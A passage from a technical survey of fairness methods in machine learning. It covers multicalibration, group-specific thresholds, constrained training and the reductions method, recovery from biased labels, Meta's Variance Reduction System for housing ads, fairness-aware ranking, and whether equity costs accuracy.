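Correcting older people's scores raises group B's average to 0.525, so the engineer has to go back and lower it. The corrections eventually end because each one moves the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α²γ), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population.

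The table shows a simplified version that corrects only each subgroup's average. Full multicalibration applies the same steps to people in a subgroup who have nearly the same score, so that a score of 0.3 means about 30% in every subgroup. The guarantee covers only the subgroups on the list. In the fifth row, the averages for group B and for older people are both right, but the average for older people in B is still seven points too low and will remain so until someone adds that combination to the list.

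Multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it can raise a model's average squared error by no more than a small multiple of the tolerance, and that any large change to the scores is an improvement. They also state that the method does not address unfair data. If the service ran multicalibration on records of heavy use, it would get the same harmful scores of 0.90 and 0.50 as before, even with group B on the list.

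Multicalibration also needs many labelled cases. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, puts the number needed for an error of ε at about 1/ε³ when the list of subgroups is finite. Leaving aside constant factors, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 cases and an error of 0.05 about 8,000. Few organisations can audit that many people. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes a similar problem with ordinary recalibration, where a small dataset can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Okoroafor also proves that for some families of subgroups, computing the multicalibration error of a given model is harder than training a multicalibrated one, so a regulator checking a model may face a harder task than the organisation that trained it.

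The method works at very large scale where outcomes are plentiful. According to *MCGrad* (2025), Meta uses a version of it on hundreds of models, which make over a million predictions a second. In live experiments on 27 models, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. Both methods fit scores to recorded outcomes, so these experiments are no evidence that either can correct for bias in those outcomes.

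### Group thresholds

Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the scores unchanged and, where the law allows it, setting a different threshold for each group. Each threshold gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate, and raising the threshold lowers both. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives each group's *ROC curve*.

For equal opportunity, the designer picks a true positive rate, such as 80%, and reads off the threshold that achieves it on each group's curve. Each rate gives a different set of thresholds, and a computer can quickly find the set with the lowest overall loss. If people with high need score 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B, thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would select all of them.

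The service can equalize true positive rates across groups without knowing the recording rates, because true positive rates measured on the labels are correct if recording depends only on need and group. An audit sample is still useful for checking that assumption. Equalized odds is harder because it also requires equal false positive rates, and those measured on the labels are wrong even if the assumption holds.

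Equalized odds may also require a lottery. Both rates must match, so the designer needs a point that lies on both curves, and the curves may meet only where the service selects nobody or everybody. Suppose that one threshold in A finds 70% of the people with high need and wrongly selects 10% of the others. In B, where the inputs are less informative, the chosen threshold finds 76% and wrongly selects 28%. The service can match these rates by also selecting one in five of the people in A who score below their threshold, at random:

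TPR in A = 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 76%

FPR in A = 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%

This helps nobody in B and only adds mistakes in A, where a slightly lower threshold would normally have found 76% of the people in need with far fewer wrong selections. In general, equalized odds limits every group to the accuracy of the group whose scores are least informative, so it gives the organisation a reason to collect better data on that group. There is also an objection from the individual's point of view, since people in one group can't get the random chance of selection that the other group gets (*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, 2023).

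Even equal opportunity requires a lottery when many people share a score. The service's original model gives everyone a score of either 1 or 0, and the service finds 90% of the people with high need in A. To match that rate in B, it would have to select all 50 people who score 1 and a random 80% of the 150 who score 0. The random selection would add, on average, 40 people with high need and 80 without. Neither group thresholds nor recalibration can distinguish between people in the same group who have the same score.

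### Why calibration and equal error rates pull apart

Thresholds that equalise error rates usually mean that a decision no longer corresponds to a single level of risk. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines how far error rates can be equalised if scores must stay calibrated in each group. Because scores are not yes-or-no decisions, the paper defines the false positive rate as the average score of people without the target outcome, and the false negative rate as the average of one minus the score among people with it. It proves that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can equalise at most one of these rates or one weighted sum of them.

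Their method makes scores less informative for the group with better predictions. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. Suppose the base rates are 50% in the first group and 40% in the second, and the designer wants equal false positive rates.

| | First group | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
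| False positive rate | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 30% | 37.5% |

If the designer gave everyone in the second group the base rate as their score, the group's false positive rate would rise from 20% to 40%. Reaching 25% takes a quarter of that increase, so the designer gives the base rate to a quarter of the group's members in place of their own scores. This widens the gap in false negative rates from 5 points to 12.5. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated scores can meet the constraint with fewer errors unless someone finds a better predictor for the first group.

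Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise error rates while keeping scores calibrated on three datasets. This added little error to predictions of heart disease in middle-aged and older people, because the two groups' weighted error rates were already similar. With income, equalising false negative rates between men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. With COMPAS, false positive rates could not be equalised, because white defendants' scores would have had to be worse than giving all of them the base rate. Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in such cases, and consider better data on the group with more errors the most meaningful improvement.

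The conflict is less severe when an organisation needs calibrated scores but only its final decisions must have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that some calibrated scores produce equal error rates with a single threshold for everyone, though the decisions generally still differ from the most accurate ones. An organisation can also keep its calibrated scores and set the thresholds afterwards. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) does this for overlapping groups defined by gender and race. On census data from Pennsylvania, its algorithm quickly came close to satisfying the chosen constraints, even though it started from an ordinary model that had not been multicalibrated.

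### How thresholds compare with other methods

Because group thresholds are simple, many researchers assumed that more sophisticated methods would do better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health coverage. In the main experiments, the groups were the four largest racial categories.

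For each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, using 20 methods with 50 random settings each. Four of the methods were ordinary learning algorithms, and the other 16 combined these algorithms with techniques that change the data or the training process to make a model fairer. They then measured accuracy and the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to threshold adjustment in two ways. Researchers required it to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, and they started from models of different quality. To compare the methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt took each finished model and chose the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how good the underlying scores are. They then picked the model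 that was most accurate after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to allow error-rate gaps of various sizes.

On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. It also needed little computation, while the slowest of the other methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for a lottery, as a gap of five percentage points did in one example.

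Other methods can still be useful, since the most accurate underlying scores on three of the five census datasets came from a model trained with a fairness technique. The study tested only equalized odds, and only on tabular data, not images or text. It treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it can't show which method handles label bias best. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if scores are close to the best possible predictions, thresholding them is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt suggest that standard algorithms already produce such scores on tabular data, which would explain their result but gives less reason to expect it on other kinds of data.

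*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) later found that methods that adjust a finished model could usually make the gaps between groups smaller than methods that build fairness into training, especially when there were more than two possible outcomes. However, the training methods could reach higher accuracy. Calibrating a model's scores before adjusting it also made the results fairer. The two studies may disagree about accuracy because Cruz and Hardt chose the best of 1,000 models, including those trained with fairness techniques, before adjusting thresholds.

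### Whether different thresholds treat like cases differently

If the service sets a lower threshold for B, it may help a person in B and turn away a person in A with the same score. These two people are alike only if the score means the same thing in both groups. With the recording rates above, a score of 0.45 means a 50% chance of high need in A and a 90% chance in B. Critics object that separate thresholds treat like cases differently, but here a single threshold does so, because people with the same chance of high need get different scores depending on their group.

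In this example, group thresholds and recalibration can select the same people. If the service selects everyone with a corrected score above 0.55, it selects exactly the people whose original scores are above 0.495 in A or 0.275 in B. Anyone who accepts a single threshold for estimated need therefore has no reason to object to these two thresholds for predicted use.

This reply doesn't work when the scores are already accurate for both groups. As in the diabetes screening example, error rates can differ even then, and equalising them means acting against good estimates of risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A testing company that lowered its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would hide a real risk from them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues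 accept that correcting for group membership can be right in other cases, for example when past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries and so its ability to repay loans. But that correction gives the group more than accurate predictions would, so defending it requires a reason other than inaccurate scores.

An auditor can't always tell from statistics alone which argument applies. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary scores. One combines a person's driving record with the language they speak at home, which helps the prediction only because it reveals their group. The other uses only wealth, which predicts repayment equally well whatever a person's race. Many people would call the first score profiling and accept the second. But Hardt and colleagues prove that the scores, groups and outcomes can have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so even an audit sample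 with perfectly recorded outcomes wouldn't distinguish them. An auditor would have to find out what the inputs measure and why they predict the outcome.

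## Fairness constraints in training, ranking and advertising

Instead of adjusting a finished model, a designer can decide in advance how large a gap between groups is acceptable and search for the best model that stays within it. With such a fairness constraint, training becomes the problem

minimise loss(model) subject to gap(model) ≤ ε

The gap can be the difference between groups in any rate the designer chooses, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate. The tolerance ε might be 10 percentage points. Companies also impose such limits on search results and advertising, where the limits change who sees an item but usually don't change the underlying model.

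### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Training procedures are good at minimising a single number, so the usual approach is to fold the condition into the loss. The result is called the *Lagrangian*:

loss(model) + λ × (gap(model) − ε)

The multiplier λ acts as a price on the gap, and it is never negative. The procedure adjusts it as follows:

1. Set λ to zero and train as usual.
2. Measure the gap.
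3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If the gap is below the tolerance, lower λ, but not below zero.
4. Train again with the new λ, and repeat until the gap and λ settle.

Suppose ordinary training leaves a 40-point gap, and each 0.1 increase in λ narrows it by 10 points. The tolerance is 10 points, and the procedure changes λ by 1.2 times the excess.

| Round | λ | Gap | Gap minus tolerance | Change in λ |
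|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 points | +30 points | +0.360 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 4 points | −6 points | −0.072 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 11.2 points | +1.2 points | +0.014 |
| 4 | 0.302 | 9.8 points | −0.2 points | −0.003 |

The multiplier settles at 0.30 and the gap at 10 points.

A *fixed penalty* also adds λ × gap to the loss, but the designer chooses λ once and it stays the same. In this example, a penalty of 0.30 gives the same result as the constraint. If new data raised the gap under ordinary training to 50 points, however, the penalty would leave a gap of 20, while the constraint would raise λ to 0.40 and bring the gap back to 10. If ordinary training left a gap of only 8 points, already within the limit of 10, the constraint would have no effect, but the penalty would push the gap to zero and could needlessly make the model less accurate.

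A penalty is simpler than a constraint. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, warn that constrained training can be unstable and even produce models that are less accurate and less fair.

### Why training needs a smooth substitute

Most modern models learn by making many small changes to their parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. A gap in selection rates provides no such direction, because a small change in the parameters shifts everyone's score slightly but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the gap stays the same.

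Designers therefore replace the gap with a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the difference between the groups' average scores or the correlation between group and score. A model can satisfy a constraint on the substitute and still have a large gap. If half of group A scores 0.9, the other half scores 0.1 and everyone in group B scores 0.5, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 selects half of A and nobody in B. One remedy is to train the model on the substitute but update λ with the actual gap.

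### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns each round into an ordinary training problem with weighted cases. Existing software can solve these problems without building the gap between groups into the training procedure.

To see where the weights come from, suppose the service wants similar selection rates in both groups and λ is currently 0.1. Selecting one more person raises the group's rate by 1/800 in A but by 1/200 in B. If each wrong classification adds 1 to the loss, selecting someone in A adds another 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, because it widens the gap between the rates. Selecting someone in B subtracts 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

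| | Cost of selecting | Cost of not selecting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, heavy use | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Group A, no heavy use | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Group B, heavy use | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Group B, no heavy use | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. These weights push in the same direction as Kamiran and Calders's, but they change each round with the measured gap. Once λ passes 0.2, the discount in B exceeds the cost of an error, so the procedure treats people in B who lack the label as if they had it.

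The method's final output is a random choice among the models from all the rounds. Suppose only three models are available and the tolerance is 10 points.

| | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.10 | 40 points |
| Second model | 0.17 | 10 points |
| Third model | 0.18 | 0 points |

The first model has the lowest total when λ is below 0.2, and the third does when λ is above 0.2. The second model never has the lowest total, so no fixed penalty would select it. The multiplier fluctuates around 0.2, and training alternates between the first model, which exceeds the tolerance by 30 points, and the third, which is 10 points below it. The excess and shortfall balance when training selects the first model in one round out of four. Using the first model for a random quarter of people and the third for everyone else gives a gap of 10 points and a loss of 0.16, which is better than the second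 model.

The drawback is that the model used for each person is chosen at random. An organisation that objects to this can train one model for each of a range of fixed multipliers and pick the best. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as random selection with two groups, but with four there are too many combinations of multipliers for it to be practical.

Given enough rounds and data, the method provably comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraint. For people outside the training data, the constraint holds less tightly in small groups, because the margin of error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the service required equalized odds, it would have data on 440 people in A without the label but only 50 in B with it, so the margin of error would be about three times as wide for the 50.

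Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupation. It generally matched or beat the alternatives. Kamiran and Calders's reweighting often left a substantial gap between groups, while adjusting thresholds removed the gap but sometimes caused more errors. In a larger comparison, Cruz and Hardt later found that adjusting thresholds does at least as well when it starts from the best available scores. Constrained training still has one practical advantage in that the finished model doesn't need a person's group as an input.

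The method can't enforce calibration or equal positive predictive values, because these are averages over people selected by the model's predictions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to tasks with more than two outcomes and to several fairness criteria at once.

### Can a constraint correct biased labels?

An equal opportunity constraint has no effect on the service's original model. That model shows no gap when measured on the records, so λ stays at zero.

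Under other conditions, training on biased labels with the same equal opportunity constraint can produce the best possible classifier for the true target, as Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data*. The designer doesn't need to know how strong the bias is.

Suppose the service's model takes need and group as inputs but not past use, and the records label only 40 of the 100 people in B who have high need. The table shows errors measured against the records, as they would be in training.

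| People selected | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | TPR on the label, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need in A only | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100% / 0% |
| High need in both groups | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100% / 100% |
| Nobody | 360 | 40 | 400 | 0% / 0% |

Ordinary training chooses the first row, which excludes all of B. The constraint rules out that row, and the second has far fewer errors than the third, so the service selects everyone with high need. Because group A's labels are more reliable, rejecting its high-need members would add too many errors. Training therefore selects them, and the constraint extends that result to B.

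#### The conditions

Blum and Stangl consider two kinds of bias in group B's data. People may be missing from it, and people with the target may carry a negative label. The proof uses five quantities:

- r is B's share of the population.
- η is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which must be the same in both groups.
- β₊ and β₋ are the shares of people in B with and without the target who remain in the data.
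- ν is the share of the remaining people with the target in B whose label is wrongly negative.

The constraint recovers the best classifier if both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best classifier appears to make fewer errors than selecting nobody would, and the second ensures that it appears to make fewer than selecting everybody would. Both conditions hold, however severe the bias, if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier misclassifies less than a third of people.

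Fairness constraints can fail when the disadvantaged group is large. Suppose group B has 800 people and group A has 200. Half of each group has high need, but the records identify only 30% of the high-need people in B, compared with 90% in A. Judged against these records, selecting everyone with high need produces 290 apparent errors and selecting nobody produces 210, so the constraint would lead the service to help no one.

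The theorem also assumes that the best classifier selects the same share of both groups, that its errors are spread evenly, and that the bias affects people in B with the target at random. The last assumption fails for the service's original model, because past use is one of its inputs. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. It also relaxes some assumptions, for example by allowing some people's outcomes to be harder to predict than others', as long as the base rates stay equal.

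#### Where other corrections fail

The correct classifier in the example above would fail equalized odds, for the same reason that the perfect detector of need failed an audit on the records. The measured false positive rates are 9% in A and 38% in B. Equalized odds does work when the only problem is that people with the target are missing from the data, because the remaining labels are correct.

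Demographic parity fails in that case. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in B are missing from the data. A perfect classifier would select half of A and only a third of B in these data, which violates demographic parity. To comply, the designer would have to reject qualified people in A or accept unqualified people in B. Sharma and Deshpande later worked out exactly when demographic parity recovers the best classifier.

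Reweighting B's cases to match A's share of positive labels corrects either kind of bias alone, but it can fail when they occur together. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B qualify, but two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data and half of the qualified people are wrongly labelled negative. The data then contain 200 people, 50 of whom have a positive label. The share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. The correct classifier makes as many errors on these labels as one that rejects everyone in B, so training may produce either. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the correct classifier.

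An organisation can't verify most of these conditions from biased data alone, but it can test how sensitive its method is to them. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes one such test, in which a developer starts with clean data, adds a known bias, trains a model with a fairness constraint and compares the result with the clean data.

#### Stating the correct rate directly

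Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anyone who imposes demographic parity is implicitly treating the labels as wrong. They propose making that belief explicit by having the designer state what share of each group should have the target outcome. The training procedure then allows for some labels being mistaken.

If the service specifies that 50% of each group has high need, the method infers the correct recording rates for both groups. As with a measurement model, this extra information has to come from outside the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the average of the two groups' labelled shares as a safe default for demographic parity. Here that average is 35%, so the method would treat the records as capturing 71% of the need in B and would treat some of A's correct labels as false.

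### Advertising that follows predicted clicks

Social media platforms choose who sees an advertisement largely by predicting who will respond to it. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, ads compete in an automatic auction each time there is a chance to show one to a user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in this auction:

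total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. It is a proxy for how useful the ad would be to that user. If women have clicked less often on ads for a certain kind of job, the system may show such ads to fewer women, so some who would want the job may not see them.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) that ad delivery can be skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser doesn't intend it. They ran job ads on Facebook with the same target audience and compared who saw them. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Because the targeting was identical, the differences came from how the platform's delivery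 system responded to the ads' content.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in violation of the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the two sides settled within days. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

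VRS adjusts bids while an ad is running:

1. It estimates the *eligible ratio*, which is each group's share of all the ads shown over the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's targeting.
2. It measures the *delivery ratio*, which is each group's share of the times this particular ad has appeared.
3. It calculates the *variance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but delivery ratios of 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%.
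4. A machine learning module raises or lowers the bid for the next viewer, whichever is more likely to reduce the variance, and the cycle repeats.

This resembles the multiplier in constrained training, but it adjusts the bids without changing the click predictions. The module doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. To measure variance, Meta uses the sex users report, estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect privacy.

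#### Compliance

The settlement set targets, which rose in stages, for the share of housing ads whose variance had to be below 10% or 5%. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 82.6% of larger ads had to meet the 10% limit for sex by April 2023, and 91.7% by December. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. The table shows figures for ads that appeared more than 1,000 times, taken from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and an earlier report by the firm.

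| Limit on variance | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and all four results improved. However, Meta chose the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the government's consent, and paid it. Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta has to be before assigning someone to a racial group.

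Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, but the government's case page lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, from October 2024. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* was last updated on 24 January 2025. These records don't show how VRS performed after August 2024 or whether Meta has kept it since the oversight period ended.

#### An independent test

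Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf, education and insurance. They switched VRS on for one ad in each pair by declaring it to be about housing. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, with audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. For gender, it was usually below 5% even without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used VRS. This may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were, but the test still shows that VRS made delivery much more uniform across kinds of ads.

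However, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Four of six tests of a hair product ad that the system would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women showed *levelling down*, in which both groups saw the ad less. The settlement permits this because it limits the difference between groups but does not require total views to stay the same.

Imana and colleagues identify two other weaknesses in the targets:

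- They count views instead of people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance by gender is zero.
- They count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Meta could therefore leave 19% of its housing ads outside the 10% limit for race and exclude most views. The researchers present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta does it.

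Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but in the test it seemed to have much less effect on them. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% when the ad was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as employment or credit. This comparison used only one ad, repeated on three audiences.

The researchers also split each $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could use its existing estimates to divide the budget for them. The higher cost therefore seems to come from the design of VRS rather than the goal of balanced delivery.

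### Ranking job candidates and recommendations

A fairness constraint on a ranking needs to apply to the top k results for every k, because people look mainly at the top. If 40% of qualified candidates are women, a list can match that share overall and still put all the women at the bottom.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a system that LinkedIn built for Recruiter, its tool for finding job candidates. The system first scores the candidates, then re-ranks them so that each group's share near the top reflects its share of the candidates who match the search. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the first five places must include at least two women and the first ten at least four. The algorithm fills the list from the top. It normally takes the highest-scoring candidate left, but if a group is about to fall below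 its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring candidate left in that group.

In a live experiment, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and LinkedIn found no significant effect on its business measures. It then introduced the system for all Recruiter users. The experiment doesn't show whether more women were hired, or whether the scores were equally accurate for men and women. The baseline can also be biased, since a search for a particular job title excludes people who have done the same work under another title.

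Google changed the training instead. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) take pairs of items in which a user clicked one, measure how often the system scored the clicked item higher, and compare the results for items from different groups. If the clicked item scores higher in 80% of pairs when it comes from group A but only 60% when it comes from group B, the system underrates items from B that users want. The data come from randomised experiments because ordinary clicks depend on which items the system already showed people.

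"Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons" adds a penalty to the training loss to reduce the gap in pairwise accuracy between groups of items. The penalty is a smooth substitute for the gap and grows with the correlation between the clicked item's group and the difference in score between the clicked and unclicked items. It significantly narrowed the gap in a large recommendation system in use at Google. Because the groups consist of items, the method protects the people who make or offer them more directly than those who view them. It also treats a click as the correct answer. If users click less on good items from one group because of prejudice or unfamiliar names, equal pairwise accuracy will preserve that disadvantage.

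### Balancing the outcome without repairing the proxy

All three companies kept clicks or existing scores as the measure of what people want. The running example shows how much that can matter. Suppose the service must select 41% of each group but still ranks people by past use. In A, it selects 328 of the 360 heavy users. In B, it selects all 50 heavy users and fills the remaining 32 places at random from the other 150 people. About 11 of those 32 will have high need. The service now finds 82% of the people in need in A and 61% in B, so the gap falls from 40 points to 21. But the number of people in need who go without help rises from 90 to 111, because the service still can't tell who in B needs it. Switching to the questionnaire reduced the gap to 10 points and the number without help to 60.

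The case for balancing is stronger when exposure is the goal. A housing law may aim to give people of every race the same chance to learn about a vacant flat, whether or not they would click on the ad. A platform can then measure success by who saw the ad, and it would need a constraint even if its click predictions improved. It still has to choose what to balance. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that platforms should count the people an ad reaches, prevent levelling down and cover characteristics that VRS ignores, such as disability and national origin.

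Ebadolahi also wants platforms to ask users which opportunities they would like to see. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other products. Either change would address the proxy itself. Users who switched the predictions off would probably see more ads that didn't interest them, but the platform would no longer use other people's clicks to decide which homes and jobs to show them.

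## Whether equity costs accuracy

Balancing who saw their ads made it more expensive for Meta's advertisers to reach people, and many researchers expect any correction for a disadvantaged group to have a similar cost in accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, call this the prevailing view. The argument for it is short:

1. Ordinary training finds the model with the fewest errors on the label.
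2. A fairness constraint leaves fewer models to choose from.
3. Adding the constraint therefore can't reduce errors on the label.
4. Errors on the label are the errors that matter.
5. Equity therefore costs accuracy.

Even if every premise is true, it doesn't follow that an equity constraint must reduce accuracy. The best model that satisfies the constraint can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but it can be equally accurate, as it is when the most accurate model already satisfies the constraint. The premises are also open to doubt.

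### Training may not find the best model

Training reduces errors on past cases, but the model that does best on those may not do best on new ones. Wick and colleagues simulated training data that under-represented the disadvantaged group among people with positive labels. They then penalised the gap between the groups' average scores, measuring it on a separate, representative set of unlabelled cases. The resulting model was fairer and more accurate than an ordinary one, even when they tested it on biased labels. But when they corrected the gap using only the training data, the models overcompensated, favouring the disadvantaged group and losing accuracy.

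*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that one technique for randomly altering an image model's training pictures improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets, although it wasn't designed to reduce bias. Methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss markedly reduced accuracy. No method was best on every dataset, and carefully tuned ordinary training often matched or beat the specialised methods. A fairness method may therefore appear to maintain or even improve accuracy because researchers compared it with a badly tuned model.

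### Better information adds options

A fairness constraint rules out some of the available models, but an organisation can make more models available by collecting more information. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity to inputs that are less informative about one group than about another.

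In their example, an organisation selects people by exam score, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people score 4 on average in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so the scores distinguish qualified from unqualified people less well in B. Scores for qualified and unqualified people in each group follow separate normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

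The most accurate cut-off in A is 2, which rejects 2.3% of qualified people. The most accurate cut-off in B is 2.5, which rejects 6.7%. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, and one way to match them is to lower B's cut-off to 2.

| Rule for group B | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate cut-off | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
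| Cut-off that matches A | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Rule that matches A, with a second exam | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

The organisation could instead raise A's cut-off to 2.5, which would increase the error in A from 2.3% to 3.7% and leave the error in B unchanged. A second exam, on which people in B average 1 if unqualified and 2 if qualified, removes much of the loss of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove that extra inputs make a group easier to classify only if they contain information about the outcome that the existing inputs lack.

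Gathering more information also takes effort, and asking only group B to sit a second exam would put that extra burden on the people the correction should help. Dutta and colleagues reply that an organisation can ask everyone for the extra information, and that applicants for jobs or loans often welcome another chance to show their strengths.

They also prove that for any such correction, one can construct an "ideal" dataset on which the corrected rule is the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in B would score 0 on average in that dataset, as they do in A. The theorem shows that the measured loss of accuracy depends on the data used to measure it. The ideal dataset exists whether or not the real one is biased, so the theorem isn't evidence that a particular correction is right.

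### Accuracy on a biased label

The argument's fourth premise fails whenever the label is biased. In the running example, a perfect predictor of need disagrees with the label on 90 of the 1,000 people, so it appears only 91% accurate. A perfect predictor of the label is wrong about the need of those same 90 people. Switching from predicting the label to predicting need therefore makes predictions of need nine percentage points more accurate, even though accuracy measured against the label falls by nine points.

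The table adds two corrections from earlier sections. For the questionnaire, it is based on the assumption that people the records miss are as likely as anyone else to be missed by the questionnaire.

| Whom the service selects | Accuracy on the label | Accuracy about need |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the label | 100% | 91% |
| 41% of each group, ranked by past use | 94% | 87% |
| Everyone the questionnaire identifies | 88% | 94% |
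| Everyone with high need | 91% | 100% |

A manager who looked only at the label would rank the questionnaire last, although it is the second-best option. The hospital algorithm that switched from predicting cost to predicting illness would also look worse than it is if judged only on cost. But not every correction helps, even when the label is biased. Selecting 41% of each group by past use reduces accuracy on both measures.

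Wick and colleagues tested this with the COMPAS data. They treated the recorded reoffending labels as correct and removed some cases to make the groups' base rates equal. They then added bias to the labels and trained models with and without fairness corrections. The corrected models were sometimes less accurate than the uncorrected ones against the biased labels, but they were more accurate against the original labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

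The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' true base rates are equal. When the researchers kept the difference in base rates from the original data, the corrections reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after the added bias became large enough. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its labels exaggerate the difference between groups, and by how much. Without an audit sample, it can't tell whether a fall in measured accuracy reflects a fall in true accuracy.

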